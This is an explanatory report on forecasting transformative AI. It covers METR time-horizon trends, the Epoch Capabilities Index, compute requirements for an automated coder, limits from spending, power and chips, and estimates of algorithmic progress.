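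*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that METR's original straight-line fit explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But equal increases in that logarithm may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily again for longer tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

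In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

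### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests instead of relying on one set of tasks. Most tests are useful for only a few years, since early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect them by using models that have taken several tests. They assume that

score = σ(s × (C − D))

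where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, s is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer adjusts all the values together until they match the known scores as closely as possible. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It used no information about dates or training compute, yet the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line over time.

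The index has no natural unit, so Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. The relation between capability and the logarithm of the horizon had an R² of 0.85. The annual gain in capability corresponded to a horizon 7.6 times as long, or a doubling about every four months. This agrees with METR's recent trend but isn't independent evidence for it, because they used METR's data for the conversion.

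A single capability score also leaves out differences between models. On a coding test, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted, and on a test that uses images they did worse. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. On the scale Epoch AI now publishes, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, 167. The best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024.

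### From a time horizon to a compute requirement

The AI Futures Model uses METR's measurements to estimate the effective compute needed to train an automated coder, which is a narrower target than transformative AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines an automated coder as an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company developing AGI. The forecaster relates the horizons of existing models to their effective compute, guesses what horizon an automated coder would need, and estimates the effective compute at which models should reach it.

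Relating the horizon to effective compute, instead of extending METR's line by date, lets the forecast reflect changes in the inputs. The projected horizon grows more slowly if spending on chips slows, and faster if AI speeds up research.

The result is very sensitive to two guesses, the horizon an automated coder needs and the difficulty of each further doubling. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and the next doubling takes a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute, as it would if the horizon doubled every four months while effective compute grew 10x a year. The table gives the orders of magnitude still needed if each later doubling takes 10% fewer than the one before, the same number, or 10% more.

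| Horizon an automated coder needs | 10% less each time | Same each time | 10% more each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 200,000 hours (a hundred working years) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

If compute grows 10x a year, each order of magnitude in the table takes one year. If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less compute growth than the last, measured in orders of magnitude, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 orders of magnitude, so beyond a certain point the choice of target hardly affects the date. If each doubling takes 10% more, the date for a target of a hundred working years is almost six years later than for a target of one.

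The model's creators favour the assumption that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. They expect AI to eventually do better than people on tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite at some finite level of effective compute. Steady doubling would never reach that point. Even if they are right about the end point, the doublings may not start getting easier soon. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than METR's should follow the same relation between human time and difficulty. Difficulty might level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. The measurements stop at about 30 hours, so they don't show which will happen at a thousand hours.

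In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, which maintains the model, called these two guesses huge weaknesses of the method. It doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and added two other ways to set the requirement. It prefers the one that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2x, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

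The uplift an automated coder would give is easier to estimate than the horizon it would have, but present uplift is hard to measure. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees reported an average uplift of 4x, though they may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considers too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other values, reaching an automated coder would take 13 months from a present uplift of 4x and about 44 months from 1.04x.

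The other new method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters guess how much the company would earn when it first had an automated coder, then use this trend to estimate the corresponding score. To convert points into compute, they assume that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same number of points. They also admit that treating training compute as the only determinant of capability is becoming harder to defend.

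The methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue give similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Test tasks and real work

A task that a program can score has clear instructions and a definite right answer, and much real work has neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this makes METR's chart badly misleading about both present abilities and their growth. He cites figures from OpenAI on the research tasks its staff give to AI. From June to October 2026, the task length at which AI succeeded 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and also more slowly than in AI 2027, a scenario of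 very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025.

The gap in growth rates is the more serious part of his criticism. If horizons were 16 times shorter on real work but doubled just as fast, a forecast would be off by four doublings, or 16 months at the recent rate. But if horizons on real work double half as often, the error grows every year. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but they come from the kind of work an automated coder would have to do.

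In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project's forecasters had already conceded that test results are only a proxy and that such trends sometimes break. At the time, they considered METR's tasks the best basis for extrapolating to much more capable AI, and expected the trend to hold for at least a few years. Their 2026 update instead gives the most weight to coding uplift. The uplift and revenue methods partly answer Naam's objection, because both try to measure how useful AI is in practice.

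The link between task length and difficulty may be weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to repeat its analysis on questions about videos, where the time humans took hardly predicted whether AI would succeed. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relation across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

METR tested judgement directly in its November update. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas will work, but only on tasks where the answer can be checked. An automated coder might need little judgement of the kind METR tested if people still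 chose what to build. AI that also did the research would need much more of it, and a coding horizon is little help in estimating how much compute that would take.

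## How fast the compute for training grows, and what could limit it

When developers will reach a given compute requirement depends on how fast training compute grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. For notable AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI found growth of about 4x a year between 2010 and 2022. At 5x a year, the compute used in the largest training run grows tenfold every 17 months, and at 4x, every 20 months.

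### Spending, price and length

Epoch AI estimates that each year the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5x and the performance of AI chips per dollar grows 1.49x. Multiplying the two implies that training compute grows 5.2x a year, close to the measured 5x.

Training runs have also become longer, by about 1.4x a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI. Longer runs cost more, so the 3.5x annual growth in spending already includes this increase, and multiplying by 1.4 would count it twice. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 gives growth of 2.5x a year in spending per month of training.

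| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Spending per month of training | 2.5x |
| Length of the run | 1.4x |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.49x |
| Training compute (product) | 5.2x |

The match is partly luck, because the price figure covers only chips sold since 2023, while the compute trend starts in 2020. Estimates of spending growth also depend on the period they cover. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, counting only the part of the hardware's value that each run used up.

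The same growth can be split into physical quantities instead of dollars, but the parts match the total less closely. For models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that chip speed rose 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and training time 1.53x. Multiplied together, these give 3.6x a year, compared with a measured 4.2x, because many models lack a figure for one or more of the three. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year.

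FLOP per dollar improves in jumps as new generations of chips arrive. Epoch AI found almost no improvement from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use purchase prices, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight. A company renting the same chips therefore got fewer FLOP per dollar, even though new hardware kept getting cheaper per FLOP to buy.

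Longer runs can't contribute much more. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g each year, a run of L years that ends on that date achieves effective compute proportional to

L / g^L

which is largest when L = 1 / ln g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, which makes g about 4 and the best length 8.6 months. On the current trend, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, the growth of training compute would fall from 5.2x to 3.7x a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, at a higher cost per month.

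The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5e26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is 200 times the compute used for PaLM a little over three years earlier, which implies growth of about 5x a year. Estimates for many closed models are much less certain. Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 "speculative", and there appears to be no public estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026. If growth continued at 5x a year after Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 4e27 FLOP, but outsiders can't tell whether any developer has trained a model on that scale.

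### Why the stock of chips is a poor guide to the largest run

Chip sales are easier to track than training runs. Analysts usually express computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed, at about 1e15 FLOP/s per chip. By this measure, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. The capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but since 2024 it has grown more slowly than the stock, doubling every nine months (2.5x a year). Recent purchases make up most of the stock, so if sales keep growing at this rate, the stock's growth will slow towards it.

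A single training run uses very little of this stock. At a third of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 8e21 FLOP in nine months, so about 64,000 H100s could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in that time. Epoch AI estimates that data centres were running the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s at the end of 2025. The largest run can therefore grow faster than the stock for years if leading developers obtain a larger share of the chips or use more of their own chips for a single run.

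Leading developers have been increasing their share of the world's AI compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure was 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the total, with the rest going to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five, and soon afterwards their compute could grow no faster than the world's total.

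Final training runs also account for a small part of what developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of training released models with total spending on research compute. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before going public, it was 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). Most of the remainder went on running experiments, generating training data, and training models that the companies never released. The final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher than their shares of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

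Together, the two shares imply that OpenAI's final runs used roughly 1% of the world's AI compute. A hundredfold increase would use all of it, which would take less than three years at 5x a year. No developer would put all of that compute into a final run, since it also needs compute for experiments and for customers. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending lists $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference.

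A company's largest training run can also shrink while its total compute grows. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, even though OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled that year. The likely reason is that improving performance took less compute with reinforcement learning on a smaller model than with a larger round of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text.

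### What counts as training compute

Training compute was a clearer quantity when nearly all of a model's training was pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model has to make many long attempts at each task, so much of the computation is inference, and chips usually run further below their peak speed during this work. In their main calculation, Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15 to 35% of peak speed in pretraining and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. A developer that moves money from pretraining to reinforcement learning will therefore record fewer FLOP for the same spending.

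A model's training compute can understate the compute that went into making it. When a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, the smaller model's training compute normally excludes the compute used to train the larger one. The larger model may belong to a competitor. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. MiniMax's training compute doesn't include the compute Anthropic used to train Claude or to produce those answers.

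A trained model can also do better if it has more time to reason before answering, without more training compute. What it can do then depends partly on how much inference an organisation can afford. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6x. Forecasters who relate capability only to training compute will attribute gains from longer reasoning to better algorithms, or miss them.

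Total research compute avoids some of these problems, because it includes experiments, data generation and reinforcement learning. It is a better measure of the resources behind a company's progress, but a forecaster can't compare it directly with Cotra's requirement, which is for one training run. If final runs take a tenth of research spending, using the total instead would make the supply look about ten times larger and bring the forecast date forward by about 17 months, assuming compute grows 5x a year.

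### Money

AI companies have so far found the money to continue the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that this spending grows about 4x a year at Anthropic and about 3x a year at OpenAI.

The companies that build most of the data centres are much larger and are increasing their spending more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gives nearly $700 billion for 2026 and notes that some of this pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance of existing systems. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed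 the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further increases would then depend on savings, borrowing or outside investors.

Total AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI equates to almost 1% of world output or 3% of US GDP. The cloud companies have been increasing such spending by about 70% a year. Because chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, this is enough for new computing capacity to grow 2.5x a year, its current rate. For new capacity to grow 4x a year, spending would have to grow 2.7x a year. The table starts both spending paths at $1 trillion in 2027 and compares them with the current size of the US economy.

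| Year | Spending if new capacity grows 2.5x a year | Spending if new capacity grows 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion (3% of US GDP) | $1 trillion (3%) |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion (5%) | $2.7 trillion (8%) |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion (9%) | $7.2 trillion (22%) |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion (15%) | $19 trillion (58%) |

Other countries would pay part of this, but the right-hand column is still impossible unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. Even the left-hand column is doubtful by 2030. If spending levelled off, companies would keep adding chips each year and the chips would keep improving, so Epoch AI expects growth to slow rather than stop suddenly.

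Spending on a single run can stay within these limits for longer because it starts much lower. If OpenAI's spending on final runs grew 3.5x a year from $500 million in 2024, it would reach $75 billion in 2028, which the company might be able to finance. It would exceed $900 billion by 2030.

### Construction, power and chips

A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. If all of it trained one model for nine months at a third of peak speed, it would perform about 1.2e28 FLOP. That is more than twenty times Grok 4's training compute and roughly what growth of 5x a year implies for the middle of 2027. Existing hardware is therefore enough to sustain the trend until then, if xAI is willing to devote the whole site to one model for that long.

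By 2028, a single site may no longer have enough compute to keep training runs on trend. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January of that year. A nine-month run there would perform about 3e28 FLOP and end in the autumn, when the trend reaches 9e28. A developer could make up the difference by training across several sites or by using less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster.

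Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site that takes 2.1 years to build needs twelve times the capacity of today's largest site to hold the record when it opens. Companies therefore have to commit the money long before they know whether the models released in the meantime will earn it back.

Longer construction times reduce the growth rate of compute only while they keep lengthening. If local opposition, permits or grid connections delayed every new data centre by a year, capacity that had been growing 3.3x a year would drop to 30% of the planned level, then grow at the same rate as before, a year behind schedule. If each year's projects instead took three months longer than the previous year's, growth would fall from 3.3x to about 2.6x a year while this continued. Opposition that stops one site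 has little effect on a national forecast if the company can build elsewhere in the country just as quickly.

Electric power limits the total stock of chips more tightly than it limits any single training run. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. OpenAI's power use grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, or about 3x a year, while its compute grew 4x a year because newer chips need less power for the same work. If the world's stock continued to grow 3.3x a year with the same gain in efficiency, its power use would rise from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to about 300 in 2029 and 750 in 2030. The whole United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average. If the stock grew only 2.5x a year, it would use about 250 gigawatts in 2030, which would still require a very large expansion of the grid.

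The main constraints on chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than making the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Advanced packaging joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips placed beside it to reduce delays in getting data. Supply can still rise quickly when a new design arrives. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing capacity doubled because the new chips were more powerful. Epoch AI sees some signs that worldwide growth has slowed below 2.5x a year, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

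Epoch AI expects the trends in training to continue through 2030, which would bring the largest run to about 1.6e30 FLOP in mid-2030. Completing it in nine months would take the equivalent of 200 million H100s, ten times all the AI chips sold through 2025. If the stock of chips grows 2.5x a year after that, the run would use about a sixth of it, compared with less than 1% for Grok 4. This seems physically possible, but one developer would have to control far more of the world's computing than any does today and use most of its share for a single model.

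### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower compute growth would delay gains in METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon, Y, depends on effective training compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

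Here C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The constant λ measures how much more progress comes from more experiments, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. When compute grows more slowly, developers therefore discover better algorithms more slowly, as well as training smaller models than they otherwise would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute.

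If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, the result is

horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

where both growth rates are logarithmic and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues give rough values of 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. With compute growing 4x a year, the horizon then grows about 3.4x, close to the 3.3x METR first reported. If compute grew only 2x a year, the horizon would grow about 1.8x.

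The formula requires γ to be constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and 95% after they corrected for how the developers had balanced model size against training data. But the relation flattened somewhat for the largest models, and most of the horizons were inferred from other tests.

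One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, as *The Information* reported them in September 2025. Compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, they reach a one-month horizon seven years later than they would without the slowdown. The slowdown delays a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by two years, or by seven if γ falls with scale, as the flattening suggests.

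A slowdown delays later milestones more, because more of the progress towards them happens after it starts. If the growth rate halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would come a year late, while one due in 2032 would come four years late. In any compute-based forecast, limits on money and power therefore matter little if the estimated compute requirement is low, but may determine the date if it is high.

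The model leaves out researchers' contribution to better algorithms. Including human researchers changes the result little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI that could do the research itself might change the result far more, and Whitfill and colleagues say their results apply only until such AI exists.

Recent data fit strict proportionality less well. The horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four since 2024. If horizon growth always followed compute growth, OpenAI's compute should have gone from growing 3 or 4x a year to 8x or more, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4x in both 2024 and 2025. If the faster progress came from a one-time shift towards reinforcement learning, the old relation may return just as compute growth begins to slow.

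## How much better algorithms add to compute

Effective compute grows faster than training compute because algorithms also improve. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they compare how much compute it took to train models from different years that reach the same level of capability. For language models, they estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 to 60 each year. If training compute grows 5x a year, a gap of five orders of magnitude in effective compute closes in a little over four years at the low end of that range and in two years at the high end. Much of the spread arises because researchers measure different things, and only some of those measures are suitable for multiplying by compute growth.

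### From AlexNet to language models

Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained newer networks and found that the least compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7x a year. Newer networks needed fewer passes through the training images and less computation for each image. The factor would have been 30 if AlexNet's creators had stopped after 62 passes, so the result depends on how wasteful the original training was. Erdil and Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to image-recognition results and found that the compute requirement fell by 2.5x a year, closer to the 3x that Genewein and colleagues report. Cotra had assumed that the requirement halves only about every two and a half years, which made her forecast dates later.

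Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a similar statistical approach to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective quantities that grow with the publication date Y:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

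Here Y₀ is a base year, and a and b are the rates at which better algorithms increase effective parameters and effective data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if N and D stay the same. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8x reduction per year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to annual reductions of 5.3x to 1.8x.

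This estimate covers only pretraining. It also assumes that everyone who trained a model in a given year had equally good algorithms, which Anson Ho, one of its lead authors, now calls clearly false. If developers with more compute also have better algorithms, the fit attributes algorithmic gains to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if developers with little compute make up for it with better algorithms. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

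### Why later estimates are higher

Newer estimates try to include the reinforcement learning and other training that follows pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5x a year for all of training. Ho and colleagues describe another estimate, from the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He based this on the existing literature and says his guess might change from day to day. One common method is to choose a test score and fit a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. There are few such models, and some of these lines imply reductions of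 30,000x a year. Ho also cites a single comparison that implies a much smaller reduction of 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The highest estimate is 16x to 60x a year, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It comes from fitting a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least compute for their level of capability. Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, agrees that 3x is too low for this kind of progress.

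MIRI estimates how quickly developers catch up with a capability that some model already has. A developer who is catching up can save compute by distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger one's answers, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use. Later models may also have had more training aimed at the tests, and more of them reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. The 60x figure therefore helps to forecast how soon a model trained with less compute will match today's best. Multiplying it by the growth of the largest training runs would probably give dates for transformative AI that are too early.

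| Estimate | What it covers | Saving in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training of language models | 3.5x |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training of language models | 10x |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

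Estimates of algorithmic progress may agree without supporting each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates, all between about 3x and 4x a year, measure different things. One of them concerns the cost of running models rather than training them, and mostly reflects distillation.

### Many small gains and two large ones

If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Anson Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs don't look that different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the gains by testing the components of a modern language model.

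Gundlach and colleagues trained very small Transformers, the design that has dominated language models since its introduction in 2017, and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent. The components included the methods for representing word order and for keeping the network's internal signals in a usable range, and the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters. For each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No newer component reduced the compute needed by as much as a factor of two.

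The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7x, but the researchers saved only 7.9x when they made all the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. From other studies they took a further 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3x for better data, and 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Together, these savings multiply to 76x, or 1.5x a year from 2012 to 2023.

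Ho and colleagues' 2024 trend implies a total of about 22,000x over the same period, by Gundlach and colleagues' account. (Over eleven years that is 2.5x a year, so it doesn't quite match a halving every eight months.) To look for the missing factor of almost 300, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

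excess loss = k × T^(−α)

T is training compute, k is a constant, and α determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. They found α = 0.093 for modern Transformers, 0.089 for Transformers with the older components, and 0.067 for LSTMs. The first two values are so close that the newer components save nearly the same fraction of compute at any scale. Loss falls more slowly for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4 nats per token, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute more than doubles its advantage.

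The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should increase training data just as fast as model size. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but a developer who kept following the older rule as budgets grew would waste more and more compute.

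Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. They left out data and tokens because they consider those estimates too uncertain.

| Source of the saving | Factor at 1.3e22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7x |
| Mixture-of-experts and newer components | 2.6x |
| Total | 3,360x |

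The total gain is equivalent to 2.1x a year since 2012, though Cunningham and colleagues cite 2.5x from the same work. The two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically.

The 2023 figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, which used less than 1e17 FLOP according to Epoch AI. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485x, or 1.8x a year. If it were 25% larger, the total would be about 36,000x, or 2.6x a year. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have put far less effort into LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the Transformer's saving at 10x to 50x at large scale, well below 352x. There is also some evidence of faster progress at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues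 report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year, although faster chips may account for part of the fall if they measured elapsed time.

On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues may have counted too few gains as dependent on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the saving from mixture-of-experts designs keeps growing with compute. Their estimates differ (7x at 1e22 FLOP and 20x at 1e20), but both exceed the constant 2x in the table. Ho and colleagues' older data can't show how common such gains are, because letting the exponents differ between designs or change over time fit the data nearly as well as assuming steady progress at every scale.

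### When compute stops growing

Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency makes sense only if better algorithms save the same fraction of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. The models become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so there is no progress relative to that baseline. Developers who invented nothing could still record exponential progress by adding compute and keeping an old baseline.

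This makes it hard to use a compute requirement that assumes the algorithms of a base year. To convert Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP into FLOP with today's algorithms, a forecaster needs to know how much compute those algorithms would save in a run of that size, but researchers have measured the savings only in runs many orders of magnitude smaller.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast the usual assumption with a deliberately extreme alternative:

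C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Under the second formula, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T both start at 1, A triples every year, and T quadruples every year for two years and then stays constant.

| Year | T | A | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
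| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 16 | 27 | 432 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 1,296 | 256 |
| 5 | 16 | 243 | 3,888 | 256 |

The two formulas give identical results for the first two years, so no one could tell which is right using data from a period of rapid compute growth. Once compute stops growing, capability keeps tripling under the first formula but soon reaches a ceiling of T², or 256, under the second. If a transformative model required a capability of 3,000, it would arrive just before year five under the first formula. Under the second, it would arrive only if compute rose to about 55, which is 3.4 times the level at which it stopped.

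The lower A starts, the longer algorithms can improve before they reach the ceiling. If A had been 0.01 in year 0, it would have taken about four years longer to catch up with the available compute, and progress would have continued throughout. Nobody knows how far today's algorithms are from the limit set by today's compute, or whether such a sharp limit exists.

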